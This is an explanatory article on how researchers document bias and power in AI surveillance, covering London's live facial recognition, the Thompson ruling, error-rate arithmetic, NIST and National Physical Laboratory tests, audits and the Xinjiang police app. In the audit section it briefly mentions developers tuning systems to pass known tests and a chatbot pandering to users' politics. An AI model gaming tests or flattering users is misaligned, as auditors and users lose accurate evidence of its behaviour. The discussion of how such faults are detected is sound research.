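# How researchers document surveillance and unequal power in AI systems, and whether AI safety should include these harms

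## What the critics mean by surveillance, bias and power

A surveillance system is the technology and staff that collect data about people to identify, judge or influence them. A police force runs one when it searches a crowd for wanted faces, and a welfare office runs one when it ranks claimants by their supposed risk of fraud. Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Their two main complaints about surveillance systems that use artificial intelligence are that the systems make mistakes about some groups more often than others, and that they give lasting power to whoever runs them. People still disagree about whether either complaint is a matter of AI safety, partly because "AI safety" has two meanings.

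### One match in four steps

Most surveillance systems work in four steps. Someone collects data about people. Software matches the data against stored records or turns it into a score. A person or a fixed rule decides what the result means, and someone acts on that decision.

Shaun Thompson went through all four near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with an organisation for young people in areas affected by youth violence. The facts of his case come from the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the ruling on a lawsuit he brought with Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, were using live facial recognition that day, which means scanning passers-by against a watchlist as they walk past. (Retrospective facial recognition,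 also common, means searching for a stored image after an event.)

In its full judgment, the High Court (2026) describes how the technology works. Movable cameras capture faces in a public place, and software converts each face's features into numbers and compares them with those for people on the watchlist. If the similarity score reaches a preset threshold, the system raises an alert. Otherwise, it immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data. The system matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist.

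After an alert, officers look at the two images and decide what to do. Officers stopped Thompson, questioned him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. South West Londoner reported that they held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents.

Face-matching software can understandably confuse two brothers. Much of what Thompson objected to came afterwards, when officers kept demanding his fingerprints even though he had already shown his papers. Better matching might have prevented the stop, but it would not help the next person whom officers disbelieve. Critics therefore study the people who use the software as well as the software itself.

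### Counting the errors

A false positive is a person the system wrongly matches or flags, as it did Thompson. A false negative is a person it should have matched or flagged but missed. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. How likely an alert is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the group being examined.

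Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera. At its normal threshold the software catches nine in ten of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. At a lower threshold it catches all of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000. (These rates are invented, and they are far worse than the ones London's police report.)

| Place and setting | People on the watchlist | Correct alerts | False negatives | False positives | Share of alerts that are false |
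|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot, normal threshold | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Ordinary station, normal threshold | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 53% |
| Ordinary station, lower threshold | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 91% |

Moving the camera from the hotspot to the station raises the share of alerts that are false from a tenth to more than half, with no change to the software. Lowering the threshold at the station finds one more wanted person but also flags 90 more innocent people.

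Police in London have since run something close to this comparison. For six months the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on street furniture in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force reported one false alert in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, tried the technology at busy London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost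 more than £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

Both trials produced about two false alerts per million faces, but only one produced arrests. The most likely reason is a lower base rate at the stations, though the figures can't prove it. The cameras may have missed wanted people, which a count of alerts doesn't show. To measure misses, testers have to send volunteers whose faces are on the list past the camera. A rate estimated from one false alert is also very uncertain. Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the Croydon figure came from a press release, when the force had not released its full evaluation.

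A false alert rate also depends on whether the errors are counted as a share of faces scanned or of alerts. The Metropolitan Police put their rate at 0.0003%, or 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. South West Londoner gives 0.56% for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020, which can only be a share of alerts. The share of faces measures the risk to a random passer-by, but an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the share of alerts that are false.

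### Unequal error and unequal power

In this literature, "bias" usually means that a system produces more false positives or more false negatives for one group than for another. *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of commercial face-analysis software, made the complaint famous. In London, eight of the 10 people in the BBC's count of false alerts were Black, which Big Brother Watch called disturbing. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. They also said that nobody had been arrested after a false alert, and that officers had not stopped four of the 10 and had spoken to the others for under five minutes.

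Which side is right about the imbalance depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned. If half the scanned faces belonged to Black people, and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of 10 false alerts would still fall on Black people by chance about once in 18 tries. If a quarter of the faces did, this would happen about once in 2,400 tries. The threshold matters too. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which found no statistically significant differences by race or gender at a threshold of 0.6, but did find racial bias at lower thresholds. They add that a difference too small to be statistically significant can still result in unfair treatment in practice.

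Critics also make a separate complaint about unequal power, which would apply even if the software made no errors. A power asymmetry is a lasting gap between people who can watch, decide and refuse, and the people they watch, who cannot. In the Carnegie Council's *Surveillance Tech's Infinite Loop of Harms, with Chris Gilliard* (2022), Gilliard, a privacy researcher, argued that even if everyone from the homeless to billionaires were constantly watched, the consequences would fall on the most vulnerable. One question he asks about any new system is "who is going to be harmed, whether the thing is accurate or not". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) argues more sweepingly that collected data never stays limited to its innocent purpose and soon tempts anyone who wants power over a society. "Never" is too strong for a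 system that deletes unmatched faces at once, although the watchlist remains and the police decide who is on it.

Thompson's lawsuit shows how different the two complaints can be. The software had made an error about him, but he and Carlo challenged the police policy rather than the software's accuracy. They argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the software. They lost in April 2026, when the High Court found that the policy confines deployments to three situations (crime or missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a sought person will be), with written criteria for watchlists and senior authorisation. The judges said they were not ruling on the merits of the technology. LBC reported that both claimants said they would seek to challenge the decision. The police wrote the policy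 themselves, and Big Brother Watch also objects that Parliament has never passed a law on live facial recognition.

Fixing unequal error rates can make unequal power worse. If facial recognition software does badly on some groups, the obvious fix is to train it on more photographs of people in those groups. If the fix works, those people become easier to track, and the company holds more of their data. Greater accuracy also weakens the objection that persuades most people, which is that the software makes mistakes. While London's share of false alerts was falling, British police forces went from scanning 4.7 million faces in one year to 8.6 million in the next, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The Metropolitan Police cited their low error rate in the same report in which they announced they were scaling up, though this doesn't show that accuracy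 caused the growth.

Mühlhoff (2025) concludes in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* that research that uncovers bias becomes free "bug-fixing" for the industry unless it also confronts the profits behind the systems. This understates the value of the repairs. Each false alert that better software prevents may spare someone a stop like Thompson's, and a police force could improve its software without adding cameras. The danger is real only where a repair brings more data collection or wider use, which researchers can check case by case.

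### Where the ideas come from

A few books gave the field most of its vocabulary. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble showed that Google searches for "black girls" had returned pornography, and traced such results to commercial incentives as well as prejudice. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes how automated welfare decisions, housing queues and child-abuse risk scores affected poor Americans. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) is about tools that reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than the practices they replace; she called this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff described how companies record people's behaviour and sell predictions of what they will do next.

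Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) widens the subject to everything that AI consumes. Turning Point's review, *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI* (2024), lists the book's concerns as earth, labour, data, classification and the state. Crawford told Hao (2021), in *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, because it is made from natural resources and human work.

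The slogan of the power critique comes from a 2020 essay in *Nature* by Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher, who urged her colleagues to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. According to *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics (2022)*, Kalluri judges ethical work by whether it moves power from the most to the least powerful. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice (2025)* adopts the slogan for product managers, on the ground that "bias" has too many mathematical definitions for engineers to use. "Power" is hardly easier to work with, since laboratories can compare error rates but have no agreed unit for how much power a camera gives a police force.

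### Two meanings of AI safety

AI safety can mean, narrowly, research on preventing advanced AI from being misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misused or uncontrollable, or, broadly, the prevention of any serious harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* distinguishes a "Safety Conception", which covers harms of every kind, from a "Catastrophic Conception", which mainly covers catastrophes from future systems. It finds that sources often start with the broad definition and then focus on catastrophe.

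Even broad definitions of AI safety differ in ways that matter for surveillance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety (2025)* defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes, while *AI Safety vs. AI Security (2025)* defines it as the avoidance of *unintended* harmful outcomes. The second definition covers unequal error more easily than unequal power. Under it, Thompson's stop was a safety failure because nobody meant the system to pick him out, but the correct scanning of three million other people was not, because the police intended it, however much power it gave them.

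### What a claim of harm must answer

Under either meaning, somebody who says that a surveillance system has done harm needs answers to five questions:

1. Is the system in use? A patent or a sales brochure doesn't establish that.
2. What does it do? Thompson's case involved a match against a watchlist, which is a different thing from a prediction that he would commit a crime.
3. What action followed? An alert that officers ignore has different effects from one that ends in a threat of arrest.
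4. Who was worse off?
5. Would it have happened without the system?

Thompson can answer the fourth easily. It is harder to answer for claims about power, since almost all of the three million people scanned in a year walked on and noticed nothing. Carlo told the court that cameras at protests risk a "chilling effect" that keeps people from assembling and speaking, which would harm people the system never flags. The judges accepted that the risk exists in principle and noted that the policy requires officers to take it into account. But they treated much of her evidence as an advocate's opinion, and excluded or gave no weight to large parts of it.

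The fifth question is the hardest, and the police have to answer it too. An officer on patrol could have mistaken Thompson for his brother only by chance and with the brother's face in mind, so the mistake very probably wouldn't have happened without the camera. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police credit the technology with more than 2,100 arrests. Some of those people were already wanted, and officers might have found them by knocking on doors. Oswald and colleagues ask whether the same police time and money would have achieved more elsewhere. Arrest totals can't answer that without a comparison, such as a similar district with the same number of officers and no cameras.

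## Getting evidence about a system that is kept hidden

Thompson found out about the camera near London Bridge because officers stopped him. Most people scanned or scored by a surveillance system never find out, and the organisations that run such systems rarely volunteer the details. The conclusions a researcher can fairly draw depend on how the evidence came out.

### Requests, records and leaks

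Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for documents it holds. The documents prove what officials wrote, which may differ from what officers do in practice, and the body can withhold anything that an exemption covers. One requester asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, for a year of its correspondence with the Metropolitan Police about facial recognition. The entry for the request, ICO's *IC-493226-Q1V1* (2026), gives the outcome as "Information partially withheld". Outsiders can't tell whether redacted information is important. These laws mostly don't cover private suppliers, so requesters can get suppliers' test results only if a public body has a copy. Sometimes a request produces much more than documents, as when journalists obtained the model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to select welfare claimants for fraud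 checks.

Some of the most useful documents are those that officials must write by law, such as assessments of how a new system will affect privacy. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) examined the assessment for a London police trial of Foundry, a data-analysis product from the American company Palantir, and pointed to gaps in governance, transparency and staff consultation. Such gaps show that officials planned badly, but not that anyone was harmed.

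People in Britain and the European Union can also ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. Such a request might confirm that a police force kept a record of a stop. A passer-by whose face data the software deleted at once would get nothing, and police can refuse if an answer would prejudice an investigation. One person's file can't show how a system treats a whole group, so many people would need to make requests and pool the answers.

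Procurement records show what a government bought and from whom. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), an investigation of policing in Xinjiang, used them to trace the region's main surveillance system to a state-owned military contractor. Procurement records also described checkpoints that receive warnings from the system in real time, though the records can't prove that any warnings arrived.

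Leaks can supply figures that other sources lack. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal bulletins from Xinjiang. According to one, a surveillance system there had flagged 24,412 people in a single week of June 2017, and officials had sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". But the leaker chooses what to release, and journalists usually can't request more. They also have to verify that the files are genuine.

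Courts can order a reluctant party to disclose documents, but only on the points in dispute. Thompson and Carlo challenged the police policy, so their case didn't test the software. Trade secrecy can defeat even a litigant who challenges the software itself. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that his sentencing judge had seen a score predicting whether he would reoffend, while the company that developed the score kept the formula secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016.

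### How far inside a tester can get

An audit is a structured test of a system or its use against a stated standard, carried out by insiders, outsiders or a regulator. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort audits by the kind of access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and can retrain it. Grey-box access is between the two. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to everything around the model, which covers documents, source code, training data, details of how the system is used, the developer's own test results and help from its staff.

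Researchers can often get black-box access without asking the company that runs the system. They might open test accounts on a job site with profiles that differ only in race, then scrape the site (copy its pages automatically) to compare the jobs it shows each account. A consistent difference shows that the site treats the profiles unequally, but not why.

Finding no difference proves much less, because a black-box test can show that a fault exists by producing an example, but nobody can try every input to show that there are no faults. The result also depends on which inputs the testers thought of. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. They give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An outsider can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but an auditor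 with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers to users' politics.

A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It gives concrete evidence about the particular system under test, works whatever is inside, and carries less risk than handing over the model. The two papers are compatible, since the second leaves open when an auditor needs more. For surveillance, the answer depends on the claim:

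| Claim | Access that could settle it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly matches Black people more often | Black-box tests of the version in use, at the threshold the police use | The software's source code |
| It does so because of the photographs it learned from | The training data, and ideally the model | Error rates alone |
| Officers disbelieve people who show identity papers | Records of stops, and interviews with officers and the people they stopped | Any test of the software |
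| Police put people on the watchlist without good reason | The watchlist, and the reason for each entry | The written policy alone |

Most of Casper and colleagues' paper is about white-box access, which would help with only one of these four claims. Critics of surveillance more often need access to documents and staff.

### Taking apart the Xinjiang police app

In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of a mobile app that police and other officials in Xinjiang used to exchange information with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the surveillance system behind the leaked bulletins. By then the Chinese government had begun detaining Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. By credible estimates, the camps held up to a million people.

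Human Rights Watch hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, or take it apart to work out what it does. The investigators had no username or password and never connected to the system's servers. They used the app's code to recreate many of the screens an officer would see. Where a screen wouldn't load, they read its code to find the questions and menu options. They confirmed who had made the app by matching its digital certificate to that of another app the same developer had officially released. They also showed the screens to a person who knew the app, and he recognised it.

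When officials recorded someone's details, for example in the street, the app showed them a list of 36 "person types" marked for special attention. The list included people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, had given up their smartphone, had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", or seldom used their front door.

A separate part of the app sent officers "investigative missions", which were orders from the central system to look into a particular person, vehicle or event. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, an officer received the dates and the meter reading. The officer had to find out why, choose a reason from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, being a farmer, and "no explanation", and then decide whether the police should investigate further. Other missions began when the system lost track of a phone, when someone bought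 petrol for a car registered to another person, when someone stayed abroad too long, or when a relative got a new phone number. Officers on a mission also had to record whether the person used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. For people the system flagged at checkpoints, the code contained three possible instructions, which were to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

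Much of the system appeared to run on simple "if a, then b" rules. Chinese officials had described their systems as sophisticated and precise, and the code is good evidence against that description.

The app's code is weaker evidence of what happened to people. It shows the instructions the app gave officials, but not how often they followed them, and the only cases in it were mock examples. Human Rights Watch couldn't see how the central system decided that a household's electricity use was abnormal, or whether it also ran more complex analysis, and described that system as "largely a black box". This version of the app dated from 20 November 2017 and the report came out in May 2019, so the authorities had almost 18 months to change the app before publication.

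Interviews provided some of the missing evidence. One woman said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and soon afterwards took him to a camp. Her account is consistent with the list of 51 tools, but it can't show that the app led to his detention. The leaked bulletin is better evidence of that link because it gives both the number of people flagged and the number sent away.

Human Rights Watch also inferred that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. The Chinese government gives counterterrorism as the reason for the surveillance, and the app did tell officers to look for violent videos and for relatives of people who had blown themselves up. The inference is plausible because so many triggers had no link to violence, though the code can't show conclusively what its owners intended. The developer and its parent company had not answered Human Rights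 Watch's letter by the time the report went to press.

### What a regulator can demand

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, can demand evidence from an organisation without waiting for a copy of an app to turn up. *Assessment notices* (2018), a section of the Data Protection Act, lets the ICO require an organisation to admit its inspectors, direct them to documents, show them information on its equipment and hand over copies. The current law also lets the ICO order a report from an approved outsider at the organisation's expense.

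The ICO's first audit of police facial recognition, which covered the South Wales and Gwent forces, was more cooperative than those powers suggest. The ICO agreed the scope with both forces beforehand, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The auditors examined whether the police use was necessary and proportionate, whether the design was fair and accurate, and whether the whole process complied with data protection law. In August 2025 they reported a "high level of assurance". They made 17 recommendations, two of them high priority, but the published summary named only some general areas for improvement and left out the recommendations. Computer Weekly asked how the police chose watchlist images and what kept unlawfully held custody photographs off the lists, and got no response to either question.

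The police welcomed the result as independent assurance and said facial recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales. The regulator was more cautious in ICO (2025), which called the audit "a snapshot in time" of two forces and said it did not approve other forces' use of the technology. The regulator also promised to audit more forces, including the Metropolitan Police.

The timing of an audit can limit what auditors find. Essex Police identified possible problems with accuracy and bias in its live facial recognition and paused its use before the auditors came. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports 77 deployments, the last on 26 August 2025, and dates the audit to that November. The auditors could study the force's records and question its staff, but they could not watch the system in use.

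Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that by August 2026 the ICO had made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them in full or in part. The ICO recommended clearer senior oversight and better training. It also recommended that forces keep proper records of where personal information came from and who received it, take images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources and not keep them too long, and check their systems for accuracy and bias. Some recommendations concerned the law and others best practice, so 107 is not a count of breaches. Overall, the ICO found that compliance "remains inconsistent".

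Recommendations are also weaker than orders such as enforcement notices, which are legally binding. In October 2026 the ICO gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform that shops use to report crime, according to Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*.

Even with these powers, the ICO was late to learn of a known bias in the algorithm that police forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database for faces. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), published on 5 December, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

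The ICO had published its favourable report on South Wales and Gwent less than four months earlier. Checking that a force has sound procedures doesn't reveal whether its software makes more errors for some groups than for others. Finding that out requires running faces through the software or getting the results from someone who has. The following March, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the technology, the training data or the choice of people on the watchlist.

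### The case for secrecy, and the risks of testing without permission

Operators have good reasons to keep some things hidden. A police force that published its watchlist would warn the people on it and expose them to their neighbours. A welfare office that explained exactly what triggers a fraud check would help fraudsters avoid one. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and a leaked model can be misused.

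These are reasons to limit who can examine a system, not to keep everyone out. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests through a remote connection that never releases the model, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design a remote connection that is both secure and flexible enough for rigorous work. Another drawback of confidential audits is that the public has to trust an auditor whose detailed findings it can't read, as the South Wales and Gwent audit illustrates.

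When it lobbied the European Union in 2021, Google argued instead that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than accessing its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google has a point about error rates, which source code alone wouldn't reveal, but its argument doesn't cover cases where someone needs to know why the errors happen.

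Outsiders who test a system without permission take legal risks. Fake accounts, for example, usually break a website's terms of service. In 2016, a group of American academics that included Christian Sandvig sued the US government because they wanted to use fake accounts to check job sites for racial discrimination and feared prosecution under the federal computer-hacking law. In 2020, a federal court held that breaking a site's terms would not be a crime under that law.

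Companies can still shut researchers out. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' web browsers. The company said it was protecting users' privacy, as an order from the Federal Trade Commission required. The commission replied that its order did not prevent good-faith research.

People who gave evidence about Xinjiang risked more than having an account closed, so Human Rights Watch changed the names of all the former residents it quoted and did not disclose where it had met them.

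## Testing whether face recognition errs more for some groups

The Home Office knew about the bias in the Police National Database's face search long before the Information Commissioner's Office did. In a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the minister Sarah Jones said that her department received draft findings in March 2024. The National Physical Laboratory had produced them by running photographs of known people through the search software and counting its mistakes. Understanding the results of such a test requires some knowledge of how software decides that two photographs show the same person.

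### From a face to a match

Face recognition software turns the features of each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares the templates. In modern systems a neural network produces the template. Developers train the network on many photographs of known people, adjusting it until two photographs of the same person give similar templates and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. A template usually has hundreds of numbers, and a single number need not correspond to a recognisable feature such as the width of the nose.

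Face recognition software commonly compares two templates by treating each as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that templates had only two numbers, and that three photographs gave (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length one, so the cosine for any two is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The first and second photographs score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the first and third score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would report the first pair as a match and reject the other. Companies scale their scores differently, so a threshold for one product can't be applied directly to another.

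If a network was trained on few faces from some group, it may produce templates that are too similar for different people in that group. Pairs of different people from the group then score above the threshold more often. This is the usual explanation for unequal false positives, though error rates alone can't confirm it.

The false match rate, f, is the share of comparisons between two different people's faces that score above the threshold. It suits phone unlocking, where the software makes one comparison. A police search compares a probe image (the face being searched for) with every face in a gallery of stored ones, so it is better measured by the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return a match above the threshold.

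The second rate grows with the size of the gallery. If comparisons were independent, the chance of no false match in N comparisons with strangers would be (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate, so the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − f)^N. At a false match rate of one in a million, a gallery of 1,000 faces would give a false match in 0.1% of searches, a gallery of 180,000 in about 16%, and a gallery of 19 million in practically all of them.

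For small galleries, the result is close to N times f, and test results are consistent with this. Computer Weekly reported the laboratory's 2023 figures for NeoFace, which London's police use for live recognition and which the Japanese company NEC makes. At the recommended setting, NeoFace falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 images and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000.

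Real comparisons aren't independent, because some faces resemble many others and a gallery may hold several photographs of one person. False matches therefore tend to cluster in a few searches, so for the same average f, fewer searches produce a false match than the formula predicts.

### From labelling faces to matching them

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ labelled faces as male or female, a simpler task than matching faces. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard test collection of the time and 86% of another, so they built their own collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, which they rated on a six-point scale from dermatology.

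Overall error rates ranged from about 6% to 12%. No product was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's software was wrong 20.8% of the time, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. They took these results as evidence that publicly naming a company gets it to fix its product. That is plausible, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so their products may have been improving too. The three named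 companies could also have tuned their software to a test they now knew about.

Amazon correctly objected that labelling a face and matching it are different technologies. Software could label a woman as a man every time and still never mistake her for someone else. *Gender Shades* showed that a good average can hide a very bad result for one group, and it led people to look for such results elsewhere. But it tested labelling, so it can't support a claim that police software misidentifies Black people.

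The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had the data to test matching directly. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and images from visa and immigration applications and border crossings.

In one-to-one comparisons, many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. False match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which fits the idea that training photographs matter. Missed matches varied much less between groups, often by less than a factor of three. In one-to-many searches of mugshots,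 African American women had the highest false positive rates, but some developers' algorithms showed no detectable gap between groups. NIST named the French company Idemia as one of these developers.

NIST now publishes demographic results for each algorithm that developers submit. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives NIST's figures for Cognitec, the German company whose algorithm searches the Police National Database. West African women aged 65 and over had the most false matches, but their false match rate fell from 1.9% for a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% for one that Cognitec submitted in 2024.

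That is a large improvement, but 0.5% is still one false match in every 200 comparisons. By the formula above, searching a gallery of 1,000 women from that group at that threshold would return at least one false match more than 99% of the time. A police force would have to set a much higher threshold, and researchers would have to test searches to learn how large the gap between groups is at that setting, because a one-to-one rate doesn't show it.

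### Testing the national police search

British police search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's findings. The laboratory's full results are in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which covers the exact version of Cognitec's software that the database uses.

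The testers reused photographs of 401 people that the Metropolitan Police had commissioned for an earlier test of NEC's software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes that earlier test. The people photographed were police cadets under 18 and people from agencies for actors and film extras. Each had posed for custody-style photographs and for phone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and almost all had also taken selfies. For the gallery, the testers used about 180,000 real custody photographs of about 116,000 people, with about 30,000 images for each gender within each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

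The first 3,513 searches were for people whose photograph was in the gallery. With no threshold, the correct person ranked first in 3,510 of them. In the next 3,914 searches, the person's own photograph was left out, so any match above the threshold was false. The table converts the resulting percentages into the number of searches per 10,000 that would return a false match when the person is not in the gallery.

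| Threshold | True matches found, when present | False, white | False, Asian | False, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4 | 400 | 550 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 |

The best-known figures, 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5%, are those for a threshold of 0.8. The figure for Black people at that setting is almost entirely a figure for Black women, for whom 990 searches in 10,000 returned a false match, against 40 for Black men. For white women the number was 10, and for white men the test produced none. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate (530 against 300), but the difference was not statistically significant. Age mattered as well. The rate was 520 in 10,000 for people aged 21 to 29 and only 10 for those aged 42 and over. (Biometric Update lists older people among those with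 higher error rates, which gets the result for false positives backwards.)

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at certain settings. This is accurate at a setting of 0.8, but the ratio drops to 12 at 0.75 and to about five at 0.70. Over the same settings, the number of extra false matches for Black women compared with white women rises from 980 per 10,000 searches to 3,530 and then 5,670. The ratio alone would therefore make the software seem fairer at lower settings, even though the gap in false matches widens.

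The ratio is also imprecise. The laboratory gives the white rate as 0.04%, with a standard error (a measure of how much a result would vary from sample to sample) of 0.04 percentage points. The two numbers are equal when one person accounts for all the errors, so the errors behind the white rate probably all involve one of the 168 white people in the test. A second such person would have roughly doubled the rate and halved every ratio calculated from it. The gap between the Black and white rates is much more certain, because two standard errors either side of the Black rate gives a range of about 2.5% to 8.5%, far above 0.04%.

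Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test, but the software then missed more of the people who were in the gallery. It missed about 2% of Asian people, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people, with a rate of 17% for Black men. A missed match rarely hurts the person in the probe image, but it can leave a crime unsolved.

A false match in a retrospective search can harm a stranger whose old custody photograph comes up. The laboratory found that this stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. It also estimated who would be falsely matched if the people in the probe images had the same demographic makeup as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the top-ranked false matches. Asian men would be 7% of the people searched for and 27% of those false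 matches, and white men would be 69% and 29%.

With equal numbers of probe images from every group, Black women would have made up 37% of the false matches. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. Both estimates use a gallery with equal numbers from each group, which the real database surely doesn't have.

### The setting the police use

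These numbers describe policing only if the police use a similar threshold. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the police threshold, after police chiefs had raised it and then reversed the change. According to the Home Office's summary, at the setting the police use, the algorithm found a true match in "over 99%" of searches where the gallery contained one. In the laboratory's results, it found 97.4% of such matches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. The police setting was therefore very probably about 0.8 or lower, unless there was no threshold at all.

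So the figures for 0.8 are probably close to the mildest that fit the government's statement, and the true setting could be further down the table. The Home Office wrote that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". The main circumstance is that the person police are searching for isn't in the gallery, which is unlikely to be rare when they are trying to identify a stranger from a doorbell camera.

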